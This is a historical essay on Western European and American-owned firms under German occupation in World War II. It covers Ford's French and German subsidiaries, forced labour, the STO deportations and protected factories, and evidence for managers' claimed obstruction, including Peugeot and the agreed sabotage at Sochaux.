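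The Dutch government annulled the German decrees and created a council to return stolen property. Nelson and Shah report in *Searching for Justice After the Holocaust* that the Van Kemenade commission found the system treated Jews like any other group, although they had generally lost far more. Survivors found the process cold and bureaucratic, according to JCPA's *Judging the Netherlands* (2013). After the commission reported, the government, banks, insurers and stock exchange agreed to provide 346.7 million euros in compensation for these failings, according to the research institute JPR.

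## American companies' subsidiaries under German control

Unlike Jewish owners, who were losing their businesses, Americans who owned factories in German-held Europe kept legal title to them throughout the war. The United States stayed neutral until December 1941, so the managers of Ford's factory outside Paris could write to their parent company in Dearborn, Michigan, for the first eighteen months of the occupation. Some of these letters survive and record what an owner thought of German orders at the time, before anyone had to defend his conduct in court.

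### Ford's French company

Ford SAF, Ford's French company, was founded in 1929. From 1934 it built cars with the Strasbourg manufacturer Mathis under the name Matford. *Poissy : de la CGT à la CFT* (Loubet and Hatzfeld, 2002) dates the start of work on the company's new factory at Poissy, west of Paris, to 1938 and the start of operations there to 1940. British and American shareholders owned about 70 percent of the company until 1947.

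Before the defeat, Ford SAF made trucks and engine parts for the French army. The German armed forces wanted much the same goods, and Horn and Imlay's *The Politics of Industrial Collaboration during World War II* (2014) follows the company as it supplied the Germans from 1940 until the liberation.

Maurice Dollfus, a Ford director in France since 1929, ran the company's French subsidiary. Much of what is known about his dealings comes from a secret wartime report by the US Treasury, which suspected Ford of trading with the enemy. The Nation described the report in 2000, using files that lawyers had compiled for a former forced labourer who was suing Ford. The Treasury found that Dollfus had quickly agreed with the occupation authorities to resume production "solely for the benefit of Germany" and the countries it ruled. When the law required him to replace his directors, he chose only prominent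 collaborationists, and the Treasury believed he did this to win German favour.

In August 1940 Dollfus went to Berlin to see General von Schell, who was in charge of motor vehicles. Dollfus wrote to Edsel Ford, Henry Ford's son, that the interview had been satisfactory and that the Fords' "strict neutrality" had been invaluable in protecting their European companies. He added in the margin that he was the first Frenchman to go to Berlin. Loubet and Hatzfeld write that the company chose collaboration without hesitation, and the letters from that summer support this view.

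Ford SAF had distributed only one dividend in its history, but The Nation reports that German wartime orders soon made it comfortably profitable. In January 1942 Dollfus reported to Dearborn that the company's production was the highest of any French manufacturer. This is hard to believe, since the factory had opened less than two years earlier, unless he meant output in proportion to capacity. British bombers hit Poissy in the following months, and Dollfus moved production elsewhere. By mid-August he had repaired the damaged equipment and was preparing to return. After the war the company claimed that it had deliberately built fewer vehicles than it could have.

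### The struggle with Cologne

Dollfus also had to defend his position against Ford's German company, Ford-Werke. The German authorities appointed its head, Robert Schmidt, to oversee the Ford plants in France, Belgium and the Netherlands. Horn and Imlay treat 1940 and 1941 as a period of initial struggle for control of the French company.

Dollfus could appeal to two authorities outside Cologne, the French state and the Ford family. According to the Treasury report, he was still relying on the French state in January 1942 to protect the American shareholders. During the occupation he also worked with François Lehideux, the head of the car industry's organisation committee. In November 1940 he wrote that high officials wished to keep the good will of "Ford", and explained that he meant Henry Ford, Edsel Ford and the company in Dearborn. He may have been reminding his owners that German favour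 depended on them and not on Schmidt.

Ford's headquarters in Dearborn did not take his side. In October 1940 Edsel Ford told Dollfus he was delighted with the French company's progress. The same month he wrote to Heinrich Albert, a German director of Ford-Werke, that it was "fortunate that Mr. Schmidt is in such authority". He also told Albert that Ford might have to rearrange the ownership of its continental businesses after the war. A German victory looked likely, so he had good reason to stay on friendly terms with both Dollfus and Schmidt.

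### Ford-Werke, Opel and Dehomag

Ford-Werke was in Germany itself. So were Opel, a carmaker General Motors had owned since 1929, and Dehomag, IBM's punched-card company. Their German managers were working for their own country's government, so they were not collaborating with an occupier as Dollfus was. The American parent companies had also done business under Nazi rule for years before the war.

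Ford opened its Cologne factory in 1931. In 1936 the German government stopped Ford-Werke from buying the raw materials it needed, to save foreign currency. The parent company in Dearborn shipped rubber and other materials to Cologne in exchange for German-made parts, and agreed to let the government take a quarter of the materials for other manufacturers. By 1941 Ford-Werke had given up passenger cars and was making only military trucks. According to The Nation, Ford had built about a third of the 350,000 trucks that the motorised German army was using in 1942.

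Opel had a truck plant at Brandenburg as well as its main works at Rüsselsheim. Dehomag leased and serviced punched-card sorting machines, which German authorities used for censuses and other administrative work. The machines could count freight wagons or people, so their intended use was harder to judge from an order than that of an army truck.

### Enemy property after December 1941

Germany declared war on the United States on 11 December 1941, and American companies in Germany became enemy property. The parent companies' shares stayed in their names, but a custodian or trustee answerable to the German state took over their powers as owners. The parent companies could no longer appoint managers or collect dividends.

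Ford-Werke had tried to avoid being treated as enemy property. It had made its board mostly German, and in March 1941 it issued new shares and sold them only to Germans, which reduced its American parent's stake to 52 percent. In June its management told the Reich commission for enemy property that Ford-Werke had become "a purely German company" and questioned whether it should count as enemy property even if Germany and the United States went to war.

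The economics ministry had considered using the share issue to demand a German majority, but dropped the idea. Albert argued that without its American majority the company would be less useful for obtaining raw materials and would lose its insight into American production and sales methods. The ministry was also satisfied that Ford-Werke was already fully part of the German armaments industry.

A Cologne court placed Ford-Werke in trusteeship in May 1942, but Schmidt stayed in charge. That February, a local Nazi official had recommended him to Hitler's chancellery as a party member whom the armed forces trusted. The official saw no need for a special custodian. The managers had feared that the state would hand the plant to Mercedes or to the Hermann Göring works, but the state never nationalised the company.

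Ford-Werke continued to set aside Dearborn's share of dividends. If it declared a dividend of 1,000,000 marks, for example, the German shareholders received 480,000, while the 520,000 due to Dearborn was held until the end of the war. Ford later said it had received only $60,000 in dividends for the war years. Its accounts from the period were private, so outsiders could not check the figure.

Ford-Werke made largely the same things after it was placed in German custody. It was already devoting all its capacity to military trucks while Ford Motor Company, its American parent, held a majority of its shares and could vote them. The parent's loss of control therefore cannot explain why Ford-Werke worked for the German army, though it does affect how far the parent was responsible for what happened afterwards.

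Contact with France lasted longer, perhaps because Vichy kept diplomatic relations with Washington until November 1942. According to Thurtell's *Messaging Ford's Nazi plants in wartime*, Dollfus wrote to Edsel Ford on 28 January 1942 that the state of war made it difficult to correspond. Thurtell, a journalist and fierce critic of Ford, writes that Edsel then went to Breckinridge Long, an assistant secretary of state, who let him send a courier through neutral Portugal. On 17 July Edsel wrote to Dollfus that he, Henry Ford and another executive hoped Dollfus would "continue to carry on the good work".

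By then Edsel Ford had no practical power to stop production at Poissy. But seven months after the United States had entered the war, he chose to send praise and encouragement to a manager he knew was working under German control. The absence of any request to slow down proves little, since neither man could write freely in wartime.

### Forced labour in the German plants

Ford-Werke used prisoner labor before the court placed it in trusteeship. Just after the German surrender, Schmidt wrote that the army had called up many of his employees in 1940 and 1941, and that the company had replaced them with whoever was available, including about 200 French prisoners of war. By 1943 foreign captives made up half the workforce, including French, Belgian, Russian and Ukrainian workers.

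In August 1944 SS men brought fifteen prisoners from the Buchenwald concentration camp to the Ford-Werke factory. Karola Fings, a German historian of forced labour there, found that they worked twelve hours a day with a fifteen-minute break. Breakfast was coffee and 200 grams of bread, there was no lunch, and dinner was spinach with three potatoes or turnip-leaf soup. Schmidt told the US Army that the Gestapo, the secret police, had watched the workers with the help of a Ford employee and had cracked down on any sign of anti-Nazi feeling.

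Opel also used forced labourers. *Forced labor and multinational corporations* (Understanding Society, 2021), which draws on a book by Reinhold Billstein and three co-authors, reports that Opel's own security force guarded the prisoners of war and civilians who worked there, while the SS guarded concentration camp prisoners. German companies bid for forced labourers to meet production quotas, so managers took some part in obtaining these workers even though the state had deported them.

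### The dispute over the parents' responsibility

In 1998 former forced labourers brought class actions in the United States. A New Jersey judge dismissed a Russian woman's case against Ford in September 1999. He ruled that she had sued too late and accepted Ford's argument that such claims were a matter for governments, but he did not exonerate the company.

Ford had meanwhile begun its own investigation, which took more than three years and cost millions of dollars, according to JTA's *Ford Had No Control over Slave Labor at Its German Subsidiary* (2001). Ford paid for the research and published the result, *Research findings about Ford-Werke under the Nazi regime* (2001). More than 45 archivists, historians, researchers and translators worked on the report, which summarised over 98,000 pages of material, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Ford Motors Report on German Subsidiary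 in World War II* (2001). The report concluded that the parent company in Dearborn had no control over what happened at Ford-Werke and did not profit from the subsidiary's wartime operations.

The volume also contains an essay by the political scientist Simon Reich and an assessment by Lawrence Dowler that is presented as independent. *Understanding Society* credits Reich with supervising and validating the research. Reich describes a more modest role in ADL's *Ford and the Third Reich*, saying that Ford hired him as a consultant in November 1998 to help find material, comment on the findings and correct mistaken assumptions. He brought outside expertise to what was still Ford's project.

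*Working for the Enemy* (Billstein et al., 2000), which neither carmaker commissioned, reached very different conclusions. It presents Ford and General Motors as eager to do business with Nazi Germany long before the war, and both subsidiaries as indispensable suppliers to its armed forces. The account in *The Nation* drew on files from lawyers seeking damages from Ford, so they too had an interest in the outcome. However, the lawyers relied mostly on government records, including a 1945 US Army report by Henry Schneider.

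Schneider found that Ford-Werke had set up a war plant near Berlin before 1939 with approval from Ford's headquarters in Dearborn. Ford's spokeswoman replied that headquarters knew little of the German company's support for the regime before Pearl Harbor. Edsel Ford and Charles Sorensen, the two Dearborn executives on Ford-Werke's board, had attended no meetings after 1938. She also said that headquarters had not known of the foreign workers at Ford-Werke in 1940. But Edsel's letters from that autumn show that he knew and approved of Schmidt's authority over plants in occupied countries. He knew in general what Ford-Werke was doing despite missing board meetings, although he may not have known about the prisoners.

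Ford's argument is stronger for the years after 1941. According to a summary in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ford Releases Nazi Labor Report*, the report stated that Dearborn lost both communication with Ford-Werke and operational control of it. Thurtell answers with the 1942 letters between Dollfus and Edsel Ford. They show that Dearborn was still in touch with one plant in German-held Europe, at Poissy, but not that it was still in contact with Cologne. Most of the forced labour at Ford-Werke came after the United States entered the war, and nothing in the letters suggests that Dearborn could have prevented it.

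Whether Ford profited from Ford-Werke, its German subsidiary, depends on what counts as profit. If the parent company received only $60,000 in dividends, it earned little cash. But a US government report found that the value of Ford-Werke more than doubled during the war, and the parent company still owned 52 percent of it. Forced labourers helped to produce that growth, whether or not the parent company could have stopped their use.

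The historian Henry Ashby Turner came closer to the companies' view in *General Motors and the Nazis* (2005), arguing that General Motors had lost effective control of Opel before the United States entered the war. Turner had previously directed a research project on Opel that General Motors paid for.

The journalist Edwin Black made the most far-reaching accusation in *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), which describes a "strategic alliance" between IBM and Nazi Germany in which the company's machines helped the regime identify and persecute Jews. Pauwels's *Profits über Alles!* reviews the book alongside *Working for the Enemy* and Ford's report. Black's case is strongest on IBM's business with Germany before the war. It is harder to show how much the machines contributed to the killing, because German officials also used paper registers and compulsory declarations, as they did to find Jewish-owned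 businesses in France.

### What the parents recovered

Ford and General Motors recovered their German companies after the war. Schmidt wrote to Dearborn that he had always hated the Nazis. Ford-Werke rehired him in 1950, and he stayed until his death in 1962. In France, Ford SAF escaped prosecution and repaired equipment for the US Army in late 1944. Dollfus remained in charge until Lehideux, a former Vichy minister, succeeded him around the beginning of 1950.

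During the war, both Ford companies received compensation for bomb damage. Ford-Werke got about $104,000 from the German government. Thurtell reports that Hitler's government paid Ford SAF 38 million francs, or 1.9 million marks at the official rate, for damage to its Poissy plant. The Nation says the Vichy government paid. In either case, French taxpayers may have borne the cost through the occupation account.

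Ford later sought about $7 million more from the Foreign Claims Settlement Commission, the US agency that decided war claims. The Nation reports that the agency awarded it $1.1 million, after finding that Ford had used a false exchange rate and included goods destroyed by flooding. At the 1965 hearings, a lawyer for the agency pointed out that most of the manufactured goods lost in the bombing had been meant for the German armed forces. Thurtell gives the same sum but dates the payment to 1945, which must be wrong because Congress did not open this claims programme until 1962.

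*In the Matter of the Claim of General Motors Corporation*, which contains Foreign Claims Settlement Commission decisions from 1979 and 1981, puts the company's wartime loss at $33,218,307. The commission deducted $16,831,806 for federal tax benefits that General Motors had already received because of the losses, leaving an award of $16,386,501. By 1981, General Motors had received $10,941,784 in payments. The tax benefits and payments together came to about $27.8 million, or 84 percent of the loss.

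General Motors' claim covered several subsidiaries, and the award compensated it for property that enemy governments had seized as well as for bombing. A German custodian had taken over the property at Brandenburg, Magdeburg and Leipzig, and General Motors never got it back. The agency therefore awarded the full 1942 value of the buildings, equipment and other tangible property there, without working out how much the bombs had destroyed.

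In 1981 it awarded General Motors another $786,315 plus interest for property that it held East Germany responsible for taking. It rejected the claim for the machinery of the Brandenburg truck plant, because Soviet authorities had shipped it to the Soviet Union. It also rejected a claim for about 850 tons of tools, dies and drawings for the Opel Kadett, which the Soviets had used to build the Moskvitch car. The largest part of the award, $300,924, was for a Leipzig foundry. General Motors' German subsidiary, Opel, had bought all the shares in the foundry in 1942, when Germany and the United States were already at war.

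## Protected factories and labour deportation, 1942–1944

The foreign workers at Ford-Werke and Opel belonged to a labour programme that grew greatly in 1942. Gillingham points out that German recruiters in Western Europe had until then relied on Germany's higher wages, which attracted enough volunteers in 1941. But after Germany failed to defeat the Soviet Union that winter, it needed both more soldiers and more arms. In March 1942 Hitler put Fritz Sauckel, the Nazi governor of Thuringia, in charge of finding labour. According to Spina's *La Résistance face au Service du Travail Obligatoire* (2019), Sauckel brought more than eight million forced workers to Germany in two and a half years. Most came from the Soviet Union and Poland, but France was his main source of skilled labour.

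Few French workers wanted to go to Germany. CHATEFP's *L'inspection du travail et la main d'oeuvre sous l'Occupation* (2020), a study from the French labour ministry's history committee, shows that the number of volunteers fell from 12,000 a month in late 1941 to 8,500 in early spring 1942. German offices also competed for these workers. The army's armaments inspectors wanted them to stay in France and fill its orders. The Organisation Todt paid well for work on the Atlantic Wall, and the number of French workers on its sites rose from 60,000 in 1941 to 200,000 in the spring of 1943. A manager with German orders could therefore have workers whom one German office relied on and another was trying to take.

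### Three workers for one prisoner

On 15 May 1942 Sauckel demanded 150,000 skilled workers and 100,000 labourers from France by the end of July. Pierre Laval, who had returned as head of government in April, agreed with him on an exchange called the *Relève*, or relief. Germany would release one French prisoner of war for every three skilled workers who volunteered, or 50,000 prisoners for the full 150,000. Laval announced the scheme on the radio on 22 June and said in the same speech that he wished for a German victory.

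Time's wartime report *France Factories at Work* describes how French workers were selected for German factories. The factories sent requests to recruiting offices, which passed them on to French plants with suitable workers. The plants already had lists of men between 18 and 50 with fewer than three living children. In the Paris region, Franco-German commissions had visited 80 firms by July. The organisation committees also helped the industry ministry assemble teams from large French companies to work for German firms those companies already dealt with.

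Officials used economic pressure as well as persuasion. The Germans held down French wages to make German wages more attractive, and from May they closed many firms they considered inessential to free up the workers. The labour ministry told its inspectors to give the German recruiters the names, addresses and trades of everyone who lost a job.

The exchange still failed. CHATEFP counts only 17,000 skilled recruits between 1 June and 1 September. Spina puts all departures that summer at 50,000.

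### From the September law to the STO

On 22 August 1942 Sauckel ordered forced recruitment throughout the occupied countries. Laval wanted to keep recruitment under French control, so his government drafted its own law with German officials in Paris and issued it on 4 September. The law allowed French authorities to select workers and send them to Germany. More than 250,000 left between October and February.

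Some managers helped with the deportation of workers. At the Hennebont ironworks in Brittany, officials chose which men would go, and the management had a foreman call them every day and send them to the German placement office. About half eventually left. At a factory in Normandy, a labour inspector and a German recruiter selected fourteen skilled workers in the director's office. An army doctor rejected four, five signed, and five refused even when an official threatened to send them to the salt mines. The next day the recruiters chose four replacements. An unsigned account from the time calls the director's conduct scandalous.

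Taking workers directly from factories disrupted French industry, including firms that made arms for Germany. So when Sauckel demanded another 250,000 people in January 1943, Vichy widened the draft. The law of 16 February created the STO, the compulsory labour service, for all men born from 1920 to 1922, with some exemptions. Spina also includes those born in the last quarter of 1919. In six weeks, 165,000 people left for Germany.

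Men who failed to register lost their ration cards. From June every man between 18 and 50 needed a work card, and an employee could not leave the job listed on his card without an official transfer order. CHATEFP notes that the authorities could use these transfers to send workers to priority firms producing for Germany. By the summer, France had met 92 percent of Sauckel's demands, the highest share in occupied Europe.

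### The agreement between Speer and Bichelonne

Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wanted to use French workers in France, and was already doing so at some companies. Lessmann (1990), in *Industriebeziehungen zwischen Deutschland und Frankreich während der deutschen Besatzung 1940-1944*, quotes a Volkswagen manager's note of 3 March 1943 recording that Speer had put Peugeot under Volkswagen's technical direction. Peugeot's urgent tasks included work on the Kübelwagen, a German army car, and making tracks and wheels.

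Nearly 250,000 young men evaded the compulsory labour service (STO), depriving German factories of their labour. About three-quarters of them hid on farms, and only 40,000 to 50,000 joined the armed bands of the maquis.

Early in 1944 an official from Speer's ministry told Sauckel how the agreement on protected factories had come about. According to the minutes, which are in the record of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Speer had asked Jean Bichelonne, Vichy's production minister, whether he could find enough labour to move a large amount of German production to France. Bichelonne answered that he could, provided that people did not run away into the woods for fear of deportation. The two ministers therefore agreed to create protected factories, whose workers could not be sent to Germany. The official was defending the policy to its main opponent, so he had reason to stress Bichelonne's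 promise. But the bargain suited both ministers, because Speer gained French production and freed German workers for other tasks, while Bichelonne kept French workers and plants in France.

Spina dates the decision to 17 September 1943. To qualify, a factory had to produce at least 80 percent of its output for the occupier. Eligibility depended on the customer, so a shoe factory could qualify by making shoes for German civilians but not by making the same shoes for the French.

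### What the 80 percent rule meant for a firm

In 1941 German orders had brought firms money and often raw materials. Now they could also protect a firm's whole workforce from deportation, and a manager who refused them left his workers exposed to it.

A firm close to the 80 percent threshold had a reason to drop French customers, even if its manager cared only about keeping his staff. In an invented example, an engineering firm sells goods worth 1,000,000 francs a month, 700,000 of them to German customers. To reach the threshold while keeping all its French customers, it would have to raise its German sales to 1,200,000 francs, an increase of 71 percent, for which it would probably lack the steel and the men. It could instead reach 80 percent without growing by moving 100,000 francs' worth of production from French customers to German ones.

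Workers had a strong reason to move to these firms. Spina's doctoral thesis, *France and its population confronted to the compulsory labor draft (1942-1945)*, lists protected jobs, false medical certificates and joining the police as ways to refuse the STO without going underground. When Sauckel complained that the protected factories worked like a suction pump, Speer's official replied that this was "just what they were meant to do".

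Firms that served French consumers were at a growing disadvantage. They had long come second for materials and energy, and the closures of 1942 had hit them hardest. In January of that year, prefects were already reporting alarm at planned factory closures and small manufacturers' fear of being crushed by the large trusts, according to reports collected by the labour historian Michel Cointepas. After September 1943 such firms also had less to offer a young man seeking safety from deportation. Their owners could try to win German orders for civilian goods, but then less of what they made would reach French shops.

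### Departures before and after the agreement

Forced departures had fallen sharply before the two ministers reached their agreement. Spina counts more than 600,000 before August 1943, or about 60,000 a month from October 1942. His thesis gives a total of at most 650,000 for the whole period, which leaves no more than about 50,000 for the eleven months to June 1944, or fewer than 5,000 a month.

Bories Sawala (2023) used residents' registration cards to date the arrival in Bremen of a sample of 851 French civilian workers, all men, of whom 728 had come directly from France. The monthly averages below are the number of men who arrived in each period divided by its length in months.

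| Arrival in Bremen | Men in sample | Average per month |
|---|---:|---:|
| October 1940 to 25 June 1942 | 205 | 10 |
| 26 June to 7 September 1942 | 16 | 7 |
| 8 September 1942 to 19 February 1943 | 325 | 60 |
| 20 February to 23 April 1943 | 95 | 46 |
| 24 April to 20 September 1943 | 45 | 9 |
| 21 September 1943 to 3 February 1944 | 14 | 3 |
| 4 February to 9 June 1944 | 23 | 6 |

Arrivals in Bremen fell by four-fifths in April 1943, five months before the agreement, and by another two-thirds after it. Spina's totals suggest that departures from France as a whole remained high into the summer, but they also place the collapse before September. He attributes it to a shortage of people left to take, growing disobedience and more effective sabotage of the draft by the Resistance. Later arrivals in Bremen were also less useful to German industry. Among those who came under the law of September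 1942, 53 percent had completed vocational training, compared with 18 percent of those who arrived between late April and September 1943.

The agreement therefore cannot explain most of the fall, although it may have kept the numbers low afterwards.

### Sauckel against Speer in 1944

Sauckel never accepted the arrangement, and in January 1944 Speer took the dispute to Hitler. Speer's notes, printed as the Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Extract from Fuehrer Conference of 1-4 January 1944*, show that he wanted to employ about a million more workers in French industry. Sauckel wanted to bring workers to Germany first. Hitler considered the transfer of production to France extremely important, but he wanted more French labour in Germany too and told the two men to find a compromise.

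Hitler suggested designating protected factories so that the threat of deportation would push French people to work in them. Speer replied that such factories already existed. The exchange shows that protection and deportation partly depended on each other. If Sauckel had stopped taking workers, a protected job would have been much less attractive.

At the meeting with Speer's official early that year, Sauckel complained that Laval had refused in late summer 1943 to send any more people, and that "only very few Frenchmen" had arrived since. The official insisted that nobody could undermine the protected factories, because Speer had signed a solemn German promise. Sauckel's deputy, Max Timm, asked what would happen if German offices found unjustifiable surpluses of skilled workers in French plants. Field Marshal Erhard Milch wanted to discuss that with Speer first.

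Sauckel began a fourth drive in February, but it increased arrivals in Bremen only modestly, and 14 of the 23 men in the sample came from three departments in south-western France. Protection thus seems to have held reasonably well at the national level. The forced departures officially ended on 23 June 1944, just over two weeks after the Allied landings.

Speer later told the Nuremberg court that he had favoured using workers in their own countries. The judgment, reproduced on the history website PHDN, also records that he demanded foreign labour for Germany. At a conference in August 1942, Sauckel received instructions to supply Speer with another million Russians. In testimony held by Harvard Law School, Speer said that from the spring of 1943 he had received only some of the workers he needed. Sauckel's failure to supply enough workers explains Speer's support for French factories better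 than concern for French workers does.

### Belgium and the Netherlands

The Germans had used Belgian and Dutch officials to recruit workers before they made the French do the same. In July 1941 a German official in Paris held up both countries as models because their administrations already helped with recruitment. Northern France, which the Germans governed from Brussels, suffered brutal labour round-ups as early as 1940 and 1941, but censors hid them from the rest of the country.

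Belgian firms had no agreement like Bichelonne's during the worst deportations, when the Germans who placed orders could not promise to exempt workers. Gillingham argues that this changed only in late 1943, when Speer's influence over labour policy grew and continued deportations threatened public order throughout occupied Western Europe. Belgian business leaders defended production throughout as a way to protect workers. They said at first that it would prevent deportations, then that it was limiting them, and afterwards that it had worked.

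From September 1943, Speer also moved civilian production to firms in the Netherlands. Dutch managers could then argue that their orders gave the Germans a reason not to deport their staff. Before that date the argument was weak in all three countries, because Sauckel took little account of what a factory produced for Germany when deporting workers.

### Saving workers and supplying Germany

Managers later cited this protection as a defence in court, and the defence had some merit for the last year of the occupation in France. A skilled worker in a protected factory could usually stay with his family, out of the camps and away from the bombing of German cities. The owner also benefited, because he kept workers who would have been hard to replace.

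How many workers the factories saved from deportation depends on what would have happened to them otherwise. In the winter of 1942–1943, the alternative to a protected job was often deportation to Germany. A year later, a worker might have avoided deportation by hiding on a farm or getting a false medical certificate. Bichelonne had promised Speer the men who would otherwise run away, and a man who came out of hiding to make parts for the German army added to German production without having been saved from deportation. Hiding was harder for older workers with children to feed and for people who knew nobody in the countryside, so a protected job may have been their only tolerable option.

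A job that saved a worker from deportation did not necessarily deprive Germany of his labour. He worked on German orders in France, and the Germans did not have to transport or house him. The loss to Germany was clearest where a firm kept more skilled men than it needed, as Timm suspected. A manager who filled his German orders efficiently could protect just as many people, but he gave Speer what Speer had wanted from the agreement.

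## Slow work, sabotage and the managers' double game

After the war, many managers said they had played a double game, accepting German orders and then secretly hindering the Germans by delivering late, badly or not at all. This claim went further than the plea that German orders had kept workers at home, because a manager could protect his workers and still help Germany a great deal. Horn and Imlay examine the claim for Ford's French company, and Renault's defenders made a similar one.

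The claim that managers deliberately worked against the Germans is plausible up to a point. According to Lemmes, the Germans had too few people to check on French construction firms, so the firms had some informal freedom over the speed and quality of their work and could divert men and materials to French sites. But most managers who said they had used this freedom against Germany were defending themselves. *Les elites francaises et la collaboration economique* (2020) describes the defence statements sent to the national commission that purged French business as practically interchangeable, whether they came from traders, manufacturers or banks. The firms pleaded German coercion in these statements, and the similarity of the statements is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

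### Orders placed and orders filled

Comparing what firms delivered with what they had agreed to deliver tests the managers' claim that they accepted German orders but did not carry them out. For France as a whole, Lemmes reports that German customers placed orders worth about 10 billion marks with industry in four years, and that firms executed more than 60 percent of them. Many of the orders came late, when power shortages, air raids, sabotage and transport failures were holding up production anyway. Lemmes concludes that the figure at least partly refutes the claim.

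The unfilled orders do not prove obstruction either, since much of what French firms left undone could have been work in progress when the Germans withdrew. Suppose that German customers had ordered goods worth 2.5 billion marks every year for four years, and that each order took a year to complete. By the end of the fourth year, a perfectly willing industry would have delivered 7.5 billion marks' worth and still had 2.5 billion in hand, an execution rate of 75 percent.

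Delivery rates also rose in 1943, when a German defeat looked likely and managers playing a double game had more reason to hold back. Imlay (2016), in *Shades of Collaboration*, cites Radtke-Delacor's calculation that French industry delivered just over half the value of its contracts between September 1940 and December 1943, but 70 percent in 1943 alone. The 1943 figure may include goods ordered earlier and delivered late, so it does not show that firms were working harder.

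These are averages, so a builder who finished his bunkers on time could offset a factory that delivered almost nothing. Finding a double game requires looking at particular industries and firms.

### Shortage and intent in the car industry

French carmakers caused the Germans little trouble at first. In November 1940 Colonel Max Thoenissen, chief of staff to General von Schell, told German manufacturers that the French had been very obliging and that passive resistance and sabotage had practically never occurred. He was praising his own work, but Lessmann's output figures support his claim.

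| Year | Trucks built in France for Germany | Trucks built in Germany |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1941 | 33,927 | 86,147 |
| 1942 | 35,621 | 80,512 |
| 1943 | 17,281 | 92,959 |

In 1943 French vehicle deliveries fell by half, while German output rose by 15 percent. The fall is consistent with the managers' claim that they deliberately slowed work, but it could also have other causes. Germany was taking workers from French factories to staff its own, and by 1943 only seven French firms were still building vehicles. Allied bombers hit Renault in March 1942 and again in April 1943. Bombing also makes output hard to interpret in other industries. The British bombed the Philips works at Eindhoven on 6 December 1942, so low output there in the following months would be weak evidence of what its managers wanted.

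Imlay asks how far the carmakers' shortfall was deliberate. The headings of his chapter in *Industrial collaboration in Nazi-occupied Europe* (Frøland, Ingulstad and Scherner, 2016) describe French and German interests as converging until 1942 and diverging afterwards. In passages reprinted in *Quoting Industrial Collaboration in Nazi-Occupied Europe*, he argues that firms could not refuse everything and had to produce enough to keep running and appease the Germans. But they had no incentive to hunt for scarce supplies, press their suppliers, drive their workers or improve their products. They could under-produce just by showing less *débrouillardise* (resourcefulness) than in the first half of the occupation.

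On this view, deliberate slowness is hard to distinguish from the effects of shortages. A hypothetical factory has orders for 100 trucks a month and enough coal for 60. In 1941 its manager finds extra coal on the black market and builds 80 a month, but in 1943 he waits for his official allocation and builds 60. A German inspector could use the factory's records to attribute all 40 missing trucks to the coal shortage, even though 20 of them are missing because the manager stopped looking for extra coal.

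He would have run little risk, because the Germans could not be certain how much a French factory could produce even if it tried its hardest. They had left production largely to the industrialists, as Speer did in Germany, where he could count on their patriotism. German firms and agencies also kept placing contracts in what one official called a "wild chase", so it was often unclear which order a factory should fill first.

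Historians face the same uncertainty as the inspector. A manager who did his best with too little coal could have left the same accounts as one who welcomed the shortage as an excuse for slow work. Imlay's explanation is probably right for many firms, but it is hard to prove for any one of them.

### Peugeot's late deliveries

Peugeot left more evidence than most firms. Lessmann used files from both sides to study its dealings with German customers, mainly at its largest factory, in Sochaux near the Swiss border.

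| German order | Placed or accepted | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 6,306 vehicles, due by 31 March 1941 | December 1940 | Most of them by 15 March 1941 |
| Tracks for an army half-track | 1941 | About 1,100 pairs by July 1944 |
| Cylinder heads for Volkswagen | Autumn 1941 | 1,000 of 100,000 by July 1944 |
| Parts for a second half-track | February 1943 | 2 percent by July 1944 |
| Engine covers for the Ta 154 fighter | July 1943 | 0.5 percent by June 1944 |

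Peugeot was keen on some of the early work. An internal note of June 1941 called the track contract "extremely interesting", since it needed few tools and no specialised workers and would keep 600 to 700 men busy. But from May 1942 Jean-Pierre Peugeot, who had taken over from his father six months earlier, dragged out the talks on the second half-track. For months the German weekly reports recorded that negotiations were still pending. In August Thoenissen promised machine tools, 811 extra workers and a higher priority for the firm's orders, but it still took until February 1943 to settle which parts Peugeot would make.

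In January 1943 the German procurement office in Paris cited Peugeot when it discussed French factories that made difficulties over new orders, and in February officials at the German air ministry complained that the French were playing German programmes off against one another. These complaints are better evidence than anything Peugeot said later, because the people who made them had no interest in clearing the company. But a firm that was merely holding out for better terms would have behaved in much the same way. On 6 February 1943 Peugeot wrote that it was willing in principle to carry out any German order, and that it could work most efficiently by building its own vehicles.

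Once Peugeot had accepted the work, its managers sent blueprints back and forth between Paris and Sochaux, reported them lost, or changed small details so that more letters were needed. They hid raw materials, used poor tools and shipped moulds to Bordeaux and back on false pretexts. Most of this account comes from company statements and testimony from 1946 to 1948. Lessmann also takes the low delivery figures for the last three orders in the table from a report that Peugeot wrote in October 1944, just after the liberation of Paris. German files confirm the delays but not the reasons for them. In April 1944, for example, Peugeot had set up only three-quarters of the tools for the fighter parts.

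The Germans caused some of the delay themselves. Sochaux had 8,033 workers in 1943, only 5 percent fewer than the year before, but the labour drafts had taken many of the toolmakers it needed to start any new product. Volkswagen, which directed the plant from March 1943, kept changing its plans, and the local German armaments office partly blamed Volkswagen's lack of proper planning staff. In September Ferdinand Porsche told Peugeot to stop everything else for the Ta 154 fighter and the V-1 flying bomb, which his colleagues described as an accessory for motor vehicles. The Ta 154 was built of wood with a glue that attacked it, and the Germans cancelled the aircraft in June 1944, so even an eager supplier would have delivered few parts for it.

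### The agreed sabotage at Sochaux

On the night of 15 July 1943, 150 British bombers attacked the Peugeot factory at Sochaux. They mostly hit the housing and small businesses behind it, killing 125 people, but also destroyed a machine hall and most of the foundry. Harry Rée, an agent of the Special Operations Executive (SOE), the British sabotage organisation, had arrived in the region in May and was already in touch with Peugeot's management. After the raid they agreed that, as an alternative to bombing, Peugeot would let Rée's group, which included workers from the factory, choose the machines whose destruction would stop production.

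According to WW2 Today's *SOE in France 1941-1945*, Rée's contact was delighted at the chance to avoid more deaths from bombing and showed him all over the works. London then persuaded the Royal Air Force to postpone further raids, provided the saboteurs did effective damage. The SOE historian M.R.D. Foot, quoted by Spartacus Educational, praised the method for sparing lives and saving time and trouble.

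On 5 November 1943 explosives wrecked compressors in the forge. Lessmann counts thirteen more attacks by mid-March 1944, some of which disabled essential equipment for weeks or months. Jean-Pierre Peugeot also had 100,000 francs paid to Rée as a loan and passed him drawings of the V-1, which one of his directors had taken during a visit to Volkswagen that August.

German files written at the time record the explosions, so they could not have been invented later for a court. The evidence for the management's part is later, and includes company bulletins from 1945, Jean-Pierre Peugeot's testimony of January 1947 and an account Rée published in 1970. Rée's support is valuable because he had no company to defend.

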